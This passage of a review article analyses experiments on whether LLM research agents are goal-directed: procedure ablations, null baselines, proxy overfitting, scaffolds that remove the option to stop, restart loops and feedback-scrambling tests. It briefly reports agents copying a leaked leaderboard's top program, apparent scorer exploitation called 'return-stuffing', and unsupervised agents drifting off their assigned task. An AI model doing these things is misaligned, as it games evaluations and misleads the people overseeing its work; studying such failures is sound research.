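| No procedure, but with record files | 0.850 | level | above |
| No notes on causes | 0.849 | level | marginally above |
| No procedure | 0.846 | level | level |
| No predictions | 0.843 | level | marginally below |
| Overall score as the only feedback | 0.832 | below | below |
| No procedure, overall score only | 0.811 | below | below |
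| Full procedure in an enforced worksheet | 0.807 | below | below |
| Full procedure | 0.794 | below | below |

Seven of the ten arms failed to beat the no-procedure null, and only the minimal prompt clearly beat the other null. The full procedure performed worst and used about 111 million tokens per run, compared with about 15 million for fifteen one-shot sessions. Most of the full procedure's tokens were context that the model had to read, and about 4% were its own output.

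The full procedure does poorly on the capability definition of goal-directedness. Suppose the average single session is the random baseline and the best of fifteen independent sessions is what the system could achieve. The full procedure's goal-directedness is then only a little over a third, although its logs contain more hypotheses, predictions and lessons than any other arm's. The minimal loop's is about 1.5, so the best of fifteen sessions underestimates the score the system can achieve.

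The verdicts in the table are less certain than they appear. Smith tested whether the mean of an arm's ten runs would be unusual for ten best-of-fifteen results, but such results vary less than the runs do. The runs had a typical standard deviation of 0.050, which gives a ten-run mean a standard error of about 0.016. The loop with record files led by 0.004, which is well within this error. The full procedure's runs varied even more, so its deficit of 0.052 is about two standard errors. Smith acknowledges that comparisons between two arms could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.063. The registered prediction was that no reduced version would beat the full one, so the reversal is a post hoc finding, as Smith also says.

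No arm removed only the Kuhn agent, so its contribution is unknown. The actual score fell within the model's predicted range 32% to 61% of the time, depending on the arm. Most of the wrong predictions were too optimistic, and the predictions did not improve over a run, even though the model had to explain its errors. Prompting a model to perform a step does not make it good at that step. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark of experiment planning, reports a similar pattern in weaker models, which could update their beliefs but struggled to design experiments that distinguish between hypotheses and to make sharp predictions.

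The effect of detailed feedback may depend on the rest of the prompt. Replacing the results for each factor with one overall score lowered the performance of the loop without procedure from 0.846 to 0.811, but raised that of the loop with the full procedure from 0.794 to 0.832. The increase may be luck, or shorter feedback may have helped because the full procedure already gave the model too much to read. It is somewhat unclear what the first comparison changed, because an appendix describes the loop without procedure as already receiving only one overall score.

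### The work inside a one-shot session

Smith concludes that automated research is sampling, selection and remixing, and that agents do not reason beyond what they learned in training. The nulls do not show this, because in each one-shot session the model worked as an agent with tools and could search the web. It received no scores from the validator, but it could plan, write and revise before it submitted a program. Each session used about a million tokens. If 4% of those were output, as in the full procedure, the model wrote about 40,000 tokens per session, far more than one motif-finding program needs.

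An accident during the study shows that a one-shot session could involve more than blind sampling. A data leak exposed the study's leaderboard to some of these sessions, and in two of them the agent read it and submitted an exact copy of the archived program from the leading run. The agent had no outer loop, but it still found a resource in its environment and used it to get a high score. Smith deleted every session from that period, so the copies don't affect the results.

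The nulls therefore remove the restart after each result, the scores from earlier attempts and the accumulated notes, but keep whatever persistence the model has within a session. When a loop only matches its null, the sessions have not benefited from one another, though the model may still have worked towards the goal within each one. Measuring that work within sessions would require a null made of single answers, without tools or revision.

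The record of improvements also fits badly with pure sampling. Among independent draws, the $t$-th is the best so far with probability $1/t$, so the expected number of new bests in 64 attempts is

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{64} \approx 4.7$$

The original search had 17. Most were probably small changes to the current best program, which independent sessions could not make. So the loop did build on its earlier results, even if it ended no higher than sampling would have.

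In the full procedure, a run's best score was strongly correlated with its first (0.89), and runs improved by only 0.035 on average. Smith suggests that a context full of one approach makes the model continue with that approach. Fifteen cycles of a well-documented loop may therefore all stay near the first idea, whereas separate fresh sessions each start from a different place.

### The minimal loop's advantage

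The minimal loop is the main exception to Smith's reading, since it beat both nulls and used only 6.9 million tokens per run, less than half as many as fifteen one-shot sessions. A better prompt seems unlikely to explain the result, although Smith did not collect one-shot sessions with the minimal prompt to test this. The loop gained 0.116 over its starting score, so its first attempts averaged about 0.774, no better than ordinary sessions in the two pools. The improvement came later, when the model had access to its previous attempt.

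The size of the advantage may depend on a few runs. Smith reports that all ten runs ended at or above the null, that their best scores averaged 0.891 with a 95% interval from 0.846 to 0.938, and that the top run reached 0.999. Scores between 0.846 and 0.999 with this average can give such a wide interval only if they cluster at the two ends, so if the figures are right, about seven runs finished close to the null and about three close to 1. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), a study of how researchers compare evolutionary searches, repeats its analysis without each method's best run because a few lucky runs can hide the typical trend.

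Scores near 1 are also suspect here. An appendix counts 13 cases of "return-stuffing" out of 61 in the minimal loop, and none out of 38 in the loop without reconciliation. The appendix does not define the term, but it sounds like a way of exploiting the scorer. If so, the minimal loop's best runs were directed more at the score than at finding motifs.

### Results on held-out data

The 15 factors used during the runs were a proxy for the real goal. Smith describes them as real data in one place and synthetic in another. To test whether gains on these factors carried over, Smith rescored 256 programs saved from the loops and 197 one-shot programs on 53 factors with control sequences from the human genome. The best program from the full procedure scored 0.877, the best from the minimal loop 0.874 and the best one-shot program 0.876.

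This near-tie is the strongest support for the claim that looping adds little. It also removes much of the case against the full procedure, which came last on the proxy but produced the best loop program on held-out data. However, these programs were chosen in hindsight for having the best held-out scores, which a real search could not have used. The best one-shot program had a proxy score of only 0.802, so anyone who ran fifteen sessions and kept the program with the highest proxy score would probably have discarded it.

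Long optimisation hurt held-out performance in some runs. In one run without procedure, the proxy score climbed to 1.019, the highest in the study, while the held-out score rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699. (Scores can exceed 1, presumably because of a bonus for speed.) The loop may have caused this drop, since it gave the agent many chances to adapt its program to the 15 factors.

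Smith shows that selection can cause the same failure without any iteration. In the pool of 114 sessions with the full prompt, proxy and held-out scores rose together until the proxy reached about 0.87, but the session with the highest proxy score produced a program that did badly on held-out data. Selection by proxy picks this program whenever its session is in the sample, which happens about 13% of the time with a random sample of 15 sessions and half the time with a sample of 57. The held-out score of the selected program therefore fell as the sample grew. In the pool without procedure, which had no such program, the held-out score rose with sample size and levelled off.

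In this case, one bad program fitted the scorer unusually well, and searching harder made it more likely to win. No session had received a proxy score to optimise, so the over-optimisation came entirely from the rule that keeps the highest score. This differs from the inflated scores discussed earlier, where every candidate's score had a random error and the winner was only less good than it looked.

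### How far the sampling account extends

Smith also ran evolutionary systems on the motif task. The best held-out scores were 0.862 for both CodeEvolve and OpenEvolve (an open-source version of AlphaEvolve) and 0.856 for ShinkaEvolve. These systems made many more attempts than the loops, over a thousand in some cases, but their best scores were almost the same as the loops'. The highly optimised programs they produced late in their runs scored 0.58 to 0.60 on held-out data or returned no motif.

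One CodeEvolve run with added framing text in the prompt reached 0.882, the best held-out score in the study. Smith estimates about a 0.5% chance that a program no better than the one-shot pool would beat all 197 of the pool's scores. But Smith scored 36 evolved programs, and the chance that at least one of 36 such programs would do so is about 15%. Two repetitions of the same setup scored 0.805 and 0.702.

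Smith concludes that no process reliably went beyond what the model already contained. The close agreement could also arise because the task leaves little room for improvement. Under a different scoring method, MEME, a long-established human-written tool, scored 0.881 on the same 53 factors, and Smith's original program scored 0.891. If nearly every good motif finder scores in this range, a better research process would not noticeably raise the score.

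Results differ on tasks where one attempt seldom succeeds. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) has a model design what a learning agent observes and is rewarded for. On two grid-world tasks, 30 independent designs averaged success rates of 2.1% and 0.8%, while an evolutionary loop reached 97% and 76%. Comparing an average with a best result is unfair, but even the best of the 30 fell far short of the loop's result on these tasks and on two robotics tasks.

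*Agentic Reverse Engineering* (2026), in which an agent has to reconstruct a program from examples of inputs and outputs, uses a stricter baseline: the best of 40 independent attempts. This baseline had an average pass rate of 40.28%, compared with 63.66% for a loop with 40 rounds of feedback. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), which studies control programs for mobile networks, also gave the model an equal number of proposals in each setup, 64. Prompting alone gained little after the first proposals, while evolutionary search kept improving.

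These results fit the earlier calculation about partial progress, in which a loop helps most when good solutions need several changes that rarely appear together. In Smith's task, an average session already scored 0.76 to 0.78, and the best of 114 scored only 0.869 on the proxy. Smith's conclusion may well hold for problems that a model can nearly solve in one session, but the other studies contradict it as a general account of automated research. It rests on one author's work on one problem with one model, which was already behind its developer's newer GLM 5.1.

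### Advice and binding rules in data curation

Smith mostly removed procedure and measured scores, whereas *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) added procedure and also recorded what the agents tried. The agents had to choose 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,000 for a model that answers questions about images. A fixed pipeline trained the model on the chosen examples and returned its average score on eight tests. Training on random selections gave 31.9 on average and 32.5 at best, and training on the full pool gave 37.1.

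Coding agents with an open prompt did well. Over three sessions of ten iterations each, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 reached an average best score of 33.7, slightly above two human-designed methods for the same selection task. In one session, the agent began by balancing the sources of the images, then spent most of the remaining iterations making small changes to the proportions. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also spent iterations on different random seeds.

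Kang and colleagues call this an execution-research gap, meaning that the agents run experiments reliably but stay close to the first idea that works. They tried two kinds of optional advice, a list of possible strategies and a library of short cards summarising published methods. They also tried two sets of binding rules. Under the first, *self-research*, the agent had to write an observation with evidence, a hypothesis, an expected effect and a minimal change before each experiment. Under the second, *adapt papers*, each experiment had to implement a specific published method, and the agent had to rotate between categories of methods and avoid a list of worn-out strategies.

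Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each iteration by whether it tried a new kind of policy, whether evidence supported it and whether it was a shallow adjustment:

| Condition | New kind of policy | Grounded in evidence | Shallow | Mean best score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open prompt | 27% | 57% | 47% | 33.7 | 34.0 |
| List of strategies (optional) | 43% | 51% | 46% | 33.8 | 34.0 |
| Method cards (optional) | 38% | 70% | 37% | 33.6 | 33.7 |
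| Self-research (binding) | 34% | 91% | 9% | 32.9 | 33.3 |
| Adapt papers (binding) | 67% | 100% | 0% | 34.0 | 34.9 |

Optional advice changed the agents' plans more than their experiments. The agents mentioned a wider range of strategies, but the best policies they executed were still mixtures of sources in different proportions. Self-research nearly eliminated shallow moves but also lowered the score. It closely resembles Smith's full procedure, and it had the same disappointing effect on a different task and with a stronger model. The instruction to make a minimal change may partly explain this, since it encourages agents to stay near the current policy.

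The adapt-papers rules changed what the agent did. In the best session, its first five adapted methods scored between 31.5 and 32.0, below the 32.2 that a random selection had scored at the start, but the rules did not allow it to return to adjusting proportions. On the sixth attempt, it ran the untrained starting model on 50,000 examples and kept the 10,000 with the highest loss, the ones the model predicted worst. The score rose to 33.7. Three attempts later, the agent also excluded the examples with the very highest loss, which are often noisy, and reached 34.9.

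The scaffold banned easy alternatives and required the agent to try another published method, so the agent's persistence through five failures is not necessarily evidence of unusual determination. The model chose the method, adapted it to the available data and thought of the filter, none of which the rules specified. The combination hypothesis predicts this division between scaffold and model.

The comparison with the optional cards is the most informative about goal-directedness. The agent had the published methods at hand in both conditions, and it implemented them under the binding rules but mostly did not when the cards were optional. On the capability definition, this looks like a lack of goal-directedness that a scaffold can partly correct. The agent may also have had good reason to be cautious, since the worst session under the adapt-papers rules reached only 32.6. With ten iterations,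 small changes to a working policy are fairly safe, and Kang and colleagues call this choice rational over a short horizon.

The evidence for better scores is weak. The mean rose by only 0.3, and the adapt-papers sessions had a standard deviation of 0.8. In one self-research session, the agent changed only the random seed and the score fell by 0.8, almost as much as the 0.9 gap between the two highest scores in the table. Claude Code with a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 34.2 with the open prompt alone. Each session's result is its best score on the same eight tests that guided the search, so some of it is luck. Kang and colleagues did not run ten independent sessions as a null.

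The change in behaviour is better supported, though the labels partly measure compliance with the scaffold's rules. Requiring a citation for every experiment will produce experiments with citations, and the rotation rule by itself raises the share of new policies. Kang and colleagues also point out that the binding scaffolds combine several ingredients, so they cannot tell which one mattered.

Codex showed a similar pattern under the adapt-papers rules. In ten iterations, it produced nine new kinds of policy, up from three with the open prompt, and made one shallow move, down from six. Self-research cut Claude Code's shallow moves from 47% to 9%, but Codex still made six in ten iterations, as many as with the open prompt, even though it cited evidence every time.

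## Experiments that take away the option to stop

In most act-and-observe scaffolds, the model ends the run by giving a final answer. A scaffold can take that decision away with very little code, so persistence is the part of goal-directedness that a scaffold can most easily supply. Experiments can test this by running the same model in two scaffolds, one that lets it stop when it declares itself finished and one that makes it continue until time runs out.

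An experimenter has to compare the amount of work as well as the score. Suppose that a model which is free to stop does so with probability $h$ after each step, and that the limit is $T$ steps. The average number of steps it takes is

$$\frac{1 - (1-h)^T}{h}$$

With a limit of 100 steps, a model with $h = 0.05$ takes about 20 steps, and a model with $h = 0.001$ takes about 95. If the scaffold prevents them from stopping, both take 100, and the difference in persistence between them disappears. The first model now takes five times as many steps, and the second only about 5% more. Whether the extra steps raise the score depends on what each model does with them.

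### Replicating papers with and without an exit

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) ran a test of this kind on models that are now old. Each agent had to replicate one of 20 machine-learning papers without the original code, within 12 hours on one graphics processor. Its submission had to include a script that regenerates the paper's results. The researchers ran the script on a clean machine, and a language model graded the submission against a rubric that one of the paper's authors helped write and the agent did not see. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail items, covering whether the code is correct, whether it ran and whether the results match. The score is the weighted share of items passed.

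The main scaffold, BasicAgent, gives the model tools for running code, browsing the web and reading long files, plus one for ending the task. Its prompt tells the model to keep working until the time limit and not to stop before it has replicated every result. Even so, all the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often ended the task early. In the logs, they wrote that the replication was complete or that they had run into a problem they couldn't solve.

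According to an appendix, models usually justified stopping by saying that the instructions asked for only a partial reproduction. The instructions do warn that models may not be able to complete everything, and they offer partial credit. But they also tell models to use all the available time unless they have reproduced all the core contributions. Some early stops may therefore come from misreading the goal rather than giving up on it.

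The second scaffold, IterativeAgent, has no tool for ending the task. It asks the model to take only the next step, and if the model answers without using a tool, the scaffold replies that plenty of time remains and asks for the next step again. Only three of the six models ran in it:

| Model | BasicAgent (may stop) | IterativeAgent (may not stop) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |
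| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0% | not run |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | not run |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2% | not run |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |

Switching scaffolds raised o1's score by 11.2 points and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 4.9, a difference of about 16 points in the effect of the switch. This reversed the two models' order, as happened with the two Opus models on CORE-Bench.

The gain for o1 is solid, since its average rose on all 20 papers. Claude's loss is less certain, since it did worse on 14 papers but better on six. Its listed scores for the individual papers average 19.8% in BasicAgent, not 21.0%, which makes the drop 3.6 points, with a standard error of about 1.7. More than a third of o3-mini's gain comes from a single paper, on which its score rose from 2% to 46%.

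These scores also set an upper limit on how goal-directed the models were when they could stop. If random actions would score zero, the formula of Everitt and colleagues gives o1 a goal-directedness of at most 13.2/24.4, or 0.54, in BasicAgent, because it scored 13.2% there but was evidently capable of at least 24.4%. The limit for o3-mini is 0.31. Both limits assume that the new scaffold only gave the models more time. If its prompt also made the task easier, it raised the scores they could achieve, and the limits are too low.

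### What the extra work consisted of

Without an exit, the models wrote much more of the replication's code but did no better at running it or matching the paper's results. With IterativeAgent, o1's rubric score for correct code rose from 19.5% to 43.3%, but its score for running that code fell from 5.7% to 4.5%, and its score for matching results stayed at zero. Similarly, o3-mini's score for correct code rose from 5.1% to 16.4%, while its other two scores were almost unchanged.

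Most of o1's gain also came early. Starace and colleagues let it run for 36 hours in IterativeAgent and graded snapshots along the way. On the papers they tracked, its score mostly levelled off after the first hour. Its final score across all 20 papers was 26.0%, only 1.6 points above the 12-hour result. When o1 could stop early, it therefore seems to have missed about an hour of useful work. The small gains after that fit the model hypothesis, which predicts that a model that would have stopped gains little from being made to continue.

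People with doctoral training in machine learning, working on the same papers, started more slowly but overtook o1 after 24 hours. On a subset of three papers, the best of three human attempts reached 41.4% after 48 hours, while o1 reached 26.6%. People usually spend the second day of a replication going back over what doesn't work yet, but o1, when kept running, either didn't do this or didn't do it successfully.

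### The changed prompt

IterativeAgent removes BasicAgent's option to stop, but it also changes the prompt, which could explain much of the crossing pattern. Starace and colleagues found that asking only for the next step made models much less likely to finish early. The new prompt also omits several of BasicAgent's reminders, including that the model must replicate the whole paper, not a minimal example, and must check that its script reproduces every result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet seldom stopped early anyway, so it may have lost more from the missing reminders than it gained from being unable to stop.

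The difference between the two scaffolds is a sum of two effects. If $S$ is a model's score, then

$$S_{\text{new, closed}} - S_{\text{old, open}} = \big(S_{\text{old, closed}} - S_{\text{old, open}}\big) + \big(S_{\text{new, closed}} - S_{\text{old, closed}}\big)$$

where "old" and "new" refer to the prompts, and "open" and "closed" to whether the model can end the run. The first bracket on the right is the effect of closing the exit, and the second is the effect of the new prompt once the exit is closed. Both contain the same unmeasured term, the score with the old prompt and no exit. Claude hardly used the exit, so its first bracket is probably close to zero, and most of its 4.9-point loss would then come from the prompt. For o1 there is no such shortcut, and the 11.2 points could divide in any proportion.

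Starace and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. They think their new prompt suited OpenAI's reasoning models better, and suspect that Claude would have beaten o1's 24.4% if they had kept BasicAgent's prompt and removed only the option to stop. They did not run that version, so the reversal is good evidence of an interaction between models and complete scaffolds, but weaker evidence that models differ in how they respond when they cannot stop.

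### Effort that the scaffold draws out

A scaffold can also change how much a model does without forbidding it to stop. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues had agents reproduce the tables of 48 social-science papers whose results people had already reproduced. The agents received the data, a description of the methods and empty tables, but no access to the paper, its results or its code. They had to write a script to fill in each table. One measure of success is how often a regression coefficient has the same sign as in the original. Always guessing "positive" would be right 68% of the time.

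| Model and scaffold | Tokens per run | Duration | Correct sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 5.6 million | 35 minutes | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 3.3 million | 12 minutes | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 in mini-SWE-agent | 2.3 million | 8 minutes | 78% |
| GLM-5 in OpenCode | 4.6 million | 24 minutes | 79% |
| GLM-5 in mini-SWE-agent | 4.0 million | 24 minutes | 80% |

GPT-5.4 did best in OpenCode, an open-source coding scaffold, where it made more than twice as many tool calls as any other system in the study. It used many of the extra calls to read files. Such work can settle details a paper leaves out. For example, one paper did not specify which version of a statistical test it reported. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code used the default from a Python library, whereas GPT-5.4 in OpenCode rebuilt the version the original software computes and came closer to the published table.

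Kohler and colleagues attribute the better performance partly to this greater effort. But they measured effort without varying it experimentally, and OpenCode also differs from the other scaffolds in its prompts and tools. GPT-5.3 Codex, an earlier model, got 85% of the signs right in the Codex scaffold with 2.3 million tokens. GPT-5.4 used as many tokens in mini-SWE-agent and got 78% right. GLM-5 did no better in OpenCode, although it used slightly more tokens there.

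The percentages also leave out coefficients that a system failed to produce. GPT-5.4 produced 81% of the coefficients in OpenCode and 85% in Codex. If missing coefficients count as wrong, OpenCode gets about 74% and Codex about 73%, so OpenCode's lead almost disappears. It still has a large lead over mini-SWE-agent, which gets about 62%. OpenCode also had 43% of its coefficients within 2% of the original, compared with 38% for Codex. The extra work seems to have improved accuracy more than coverage. The study can't show whether GPT-5.4 in mini-SWE-agent would have caught up if something had made it work for another 27 minutes.

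### Scripts that restart the agent

Programmers who want an agent to continue overnight often don't rely on the model to keep going. In July 2025, the software engineer Geoffrey Huntley published a one-line script that he called Ralph, after a character in *The Simpsons*. DreamHost's *The Ralph Wiggum Loop, From First Principles* reproduces the line, an endless loop that feeds the same prompt file to a coding agent every time the agent exits. Even if the model declares the task finished, a new session starts with the same prompt and the files as the last session left them.

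Later versions add a condition for ending. Tessl, a software company, describes a Claude Code plugin that intercepts the agent's attempt to exit and returns it to the instruction until it meets a stated condition or someone stops the run. Claude Code and Codex also have a /goal command. According to O'Reilly's *Loop Engineering*, in Claude Code a separate small model checks after each turn whether the condition holds, so the model that did the work does not judge whether it is done. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What is loop engineering* cites the engineer Max Kanat-Alexander, who thinks such loops may have been a stopgap until the tools could do the same from a single prompt. If a tool does this by restarting the model internally, the persistence still comes from the scaffold.

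*How to stop your autoresearch loop from cheating* (2026), by the chip company Cerebras, compares two models as researchers, using a script that started a new session whenever one ended. GPT-5.4 and the faster Codex-Spark each had six hours on the same processor to improve the training of a small language model. In each session, GPT-5.4 or Codex-Spark made one change, trained the small model for five minutes, kept or reverted the change, and exited. Both models found the same main improvement, which was to change how the learning rate falls towards the end of training. The loop accepted 67% of GPT-5.4's proposals and 17% of Codex-Spark's, although Codex-Spark made nearly twice as many.

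Both models ran for six hours because the script kept calling them, but they differed in their proposals. The loop hypothesis predicts this result when an experimenter swaps the model. Each model had only one run, so the acceptance rates are rough.

A second experiment by Cerebras went worse. Agents had to find out how to run a very large model in 20% of its original memory by loading only the parts it needs at any moment. After about twelve hours without supervision, they had moved on to a different question: how few parts the model needs to keep 95% of its accuracy. They tested this by masking parts that were still loaded, which saved no memory. Their notes and results stayed in the project's files, and agents in later sessions read them and drifted further.

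The agents kept working through the night, but no longer on the task they had been given. A restart script guarantees more sessions, but it influences what the agents work towards only through the prompt and the files. Cerebras concludes that the design of the environment matters more than the choice of model. This conclusion is only plausible, because the two experiments also differed in subject and difficulty, and the company did not run the second task with tight controls from the start.

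### Instructions to continue

Autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, relies on the model to keep going instead. Its instruction file, as quoted by the coding-tool maker Verdent, contains the words "NEVER STOP" and an instruction not to ask whether to continue, because the human might be asleep. Fortune reports that the file also contains a stopping criterion. This may be the five-minute limit on each training run, which the code also enforces, according to a reader's notes titled *karpathy/autoresearch*. The code can therefore end a single experiment, but starting the next one is up to the model.

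Fortune reports that the agent ran 700 experiments over two days and found 20 improvements, an average of one per 35 experiments. A model with a strong tendency to stop after repeated failures would not have lasted that long with only an instruction to keep going.

Models apparently differ in how well they follow the instruction to keep looping, though the evidence is anecdotal. According to the website AI Productivity, Karpathy observed that Claude Opus 4.6 continued for more than 12 hours and 118 experiments, while GPT-5 did not reliably follow the instruction. Cerebras attributes what may be the same difficulty to the command that runs Codex from a script, which runs once and exits, with no loop mode. The problem lies with the model in the first account and with the scaffold in the second. Both could be partly right if the program exits when the model ends its turn and the model ends its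 turn too soon.

A user's complaint in Clauday's *Loop Daily* (2026), a digest of social media posts, points the other way. He switched from Claude to Codex for research runs over the weekend because Claude tended to suggest continuing in the morning. The two reports probably concern different model versions and set-ups, so they don't contradict each other, but they give no reason to treat obedience to such an instruction as a fixed trait of one company's models. In Ríos-García and colleagues' annotated traces, the scaffold also affected which of two models gave up more often. Karpathy suggests trying different prompts and different agents in his announcement, reproduced in Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*. The two reports are anecdotes, and a crossed experiment would test them by running each pairing of prompt and agent several times.

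### Persistence without an instruction

Both BasicAgent and autoresearch tell the model to continue, so they test whether it follows instructions. o1 disobeyed its prompt when it ended a replication early, and Claude Opus 4.6 followed its prompt when it ran 118 experiments. A model that follows instructions well would also stop after a single experiment if the prompt said so, as the architecture-search agent described at the beginning does every time.

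A model that kept working without being asked to would show a disposition other than obedience, which would be more worrying for anyone hoping to control persistence by editing the prompt. Testing for this disposition requires a prompt that states a goal but not how long to work, a task that would still benefit from more work, and a way for the model to stop. The experimenter could then add a line asking the model to continue and, in another condition, remove the option to stop. The increase in work after adding the request would measure obedience, and any further increase when the model cannot stop would measure the work that the request did not produce.

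The reproduction study by Kohler and colleagues comes closest to the silent condition. Its agents had to produce a script for each table, but they largely decided how much to check before finishing. GPT-5.4 used 2.4 times as many tokens in OpenCode as in mini-SWE-agent, whereas GLM-5 used only 1.15 times as many. Coding scaffolds have system prompts that may ask for thoroughness, so some of GPT-5.4's extra work could still come from following instructions. But GPT-5.4 worked for 35 minutes in one scaffold and eight in another, so training did not give it a fixed amount of persistence.

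## Experiments on whether the model acts on its results

A model may keep running experiments without using the results. If it chooses experiments for a purpose, different results should lead it to different choices. Researchers test this by giving the model false results, or none, and checking whether its performance changes.

### The scrambling test

In most of these tests, the model searches for *hits*, which are genes that have a large enough effect on human cells when switched off. A laboratory can switch off one gene at a time and measure the effect, but there are about 20,000 genes and the budget usually covers several hundred of them. The model therefore picks a batch of genes, reads the results and picks the next batch. Code looks up each chosen gene in the results of a large earlier experiment, so no new laboratory work takes place.

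To scramble the feedback, the code shuffles the results among the genes in a batch before the model reads them. If 12 of 100 genes were hits, the model still reads that 12 were hits, but mostly the wrong ones. The prompt and the number of rounds stay the same, and the code still counts the true hits. If the final count is no lower than with unshuffled results, the true results were not helping the model.

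Some researchers leave the results out instead, so that the model sees only which genes it has already tested. If $J$ is the average number of true hits, the two versions of the test are related by

$$J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{shuffled}} = (J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{none}}) + (J_{\text{none}} - J_{\text{shuffled}})$$

The first bracket measures how much real results raise the model's score, and the second measures how much false results lower it. The second could be large for a model that acts on whatever results it is given. A model that ignores results would score the same in all three conditions. Smith gave some agents only an overall score, which is a different test because it makes the feedback less detailed but keeps it true.

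### Three models from 2024

Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, ran the scrambling test on five gene datasets. Their scaffold was BioDiscoveryAgent, an existing system that adds each round's results to the prompt and asks the model for the next batch. Each run had five rounds of 128 genes, and they repeated each condition five times. Averaging their published hit counts over the five datasets gives this:

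| Model | True feedback | Scrambled feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.1 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 27.8 | 30.0 |

All three models did slightly better with false results. Choosing genes at random found 30.3 hits on average, so Claude's lead of about 23 hits must have come from what it already knew about genes. Qwen did no better than chance with either kind of feedback.

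The test could have missed a small effect. Scrambling changed Claude's count by between -1.8 and +5.8 hits, depending on the dataset. If we treat the five datasets as a random sample, the 95% interval includes an average loss of about three hits, or 5% of Claude's score.

The results did contain useful information. Gupta and colleagues also ran two standard statistical methods, a linear model and a Gaussian process, which predict results for untested genes from those for tested ones. The methods represented genes only by the language model's own embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent them, so they could outperform the language model only by making better use of the results. With Qwen's embeddings, the linear method outperformed Qwen on all five datasets. With Llama's, at least one of the two methods outperformed Llama on four. The largest gap was on a dataset about an immune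 signal, where the Gaussian process found 148 hits and Llama found 39. However, the published Gaussian process scores are identical for both sets of embeddings, which may be a copying error.

Gupta and colleagues then tested a hybrid method in which the model names five promising genes per round and code fills the batch with untested genes similar to those five. With Claude 4 Sonnet, one version averaged 91 hits, compared with 59 when the model chose the whole batch with the help of a similarity tool. Replacing the model's five genes with random ones reduced the average to 48. Both the model's suggestions and the code's search therefore helped, but without a scrambled version of the hybrid, we cannot tell whether the model's suggestions improved in response to results.

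Their conclusion that current language models "do not perform in-context experimental design in practice" is broader than the scrambling test supports. The test covered only gene datasets and three models, all from 2024. For newer models, and for a second domain where the task was to find molecules with properties such as high solubility, they compared only final scores. In that domain, the linear method beat the hybrid on two of three datasets, and the hybrid with Claude 4 Sonnet won on the third.

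### A positive result with a newer model

Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, found the opposite with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their data came from Cell Painting, a method in which researchers stain cells and software measures thousands of features in the microscope images. The model had to find genes that affect a given feature by choosing 100 genes in each of ten rounds from a library of about 8,000. They used ten features and repeated each condition ten times per feature.

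Sonnet 4.6 found an average of 29.3 hits with true results, 20.4 with no results and 18.4 with scrambled results. Random choice found 11.0. Scrambling therefore reduced the average by 10.9 hits, 8.9 from losing real information and 2.0 from receiving false information. The larger figure of 13.0 in the abstract compares the agent given scrambled results with a more elaborate agent, which also kept a register of hypotheses and saw more detailed results. The model's choices also changed, and after a hit in one protein complex, it tested the remaining members of that complex.

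The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained only 1.7 hits from feedback, from 20.1 to 21.8, which was not statistically significant. The two models were almost equal without feedback. If we treat showing the results as a change of scaffold, the interaction between model and scaffold is 7.2 hits (8.9 − 1.7). Wainrib and colleagues conclude that models learn from experimental feedback only once they are capable enough. But about 45% of the genes Sonnet 4.5 proposed were not in the library, and the code replaced them with random genes. Sonnet 4.5 may therefore have learned from the results without being able to act on what it learned.

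The scaffold also did some of the analysis. Its code found the most common opening letters in the names of the hits and added them to the prompt. Related genes often have similar names, so this hint points to gene families worth testing, and a model could follow it without interpreting any results. The gains were largest where the hits belonged to gene families. On one such feature, feedback raised the number of hits from 17.0 to 43.1, but on the hardest feature it raised the number only from 12.8 to 14.3. Scrambling the results would also make the hints unreliable, and none of the study's eight conditions separates the model's contribution from the code's.

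### Withholding results from models of 2026

In the widest test so far, Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues at the biotechnology company Genentech (*Biology-in-the-loop*, 2026) ran five recent models on 20 screens, each covering nearly all human genes, with ten rounds of 100 genes. In the comparison runs, they withheld the results instead of shuffling them. Their main score is the number of hits divided by the number expected from random choice, so random choice scores about 1. The last column below is each model's lead over chance without results divided by its lead with them.

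| Model | With results | Without results | Share of lead over chance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.71 | 4.38 | 91% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4.00 | 3.65 | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.86 | 3.55 | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.00 | 2.72 | 86% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.65 | 2.32 | 80% |

Every model did better with experimental results, so Gupta and colleagues' null finding does not hold for these newer models. But the gain was small, and most of each model's success came from its prior knowledge.

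The design may exaggerate the role of prior knowledge. Edwards and colleagues used only screens on which a Gemini model could already predict some hits from the description. The screens date from 2022 and 2023, so the published results may have been in the models' training data. In their example prompt, they also tell the model to "use only your knowledge of biology" and to return a bare list of genes. The prompt includes the earlier hits but no instruction to learn from them.

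Prior knowledge was also less useful in the Cell Painting task. Sonnet 4.6 without feedback did 1.9 times as well as chance in that task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro without results did 4.4 times as well as chance in the other. This left more to learn from the Cell Painting experiments, which may partly explain why feedback helped much more in them.

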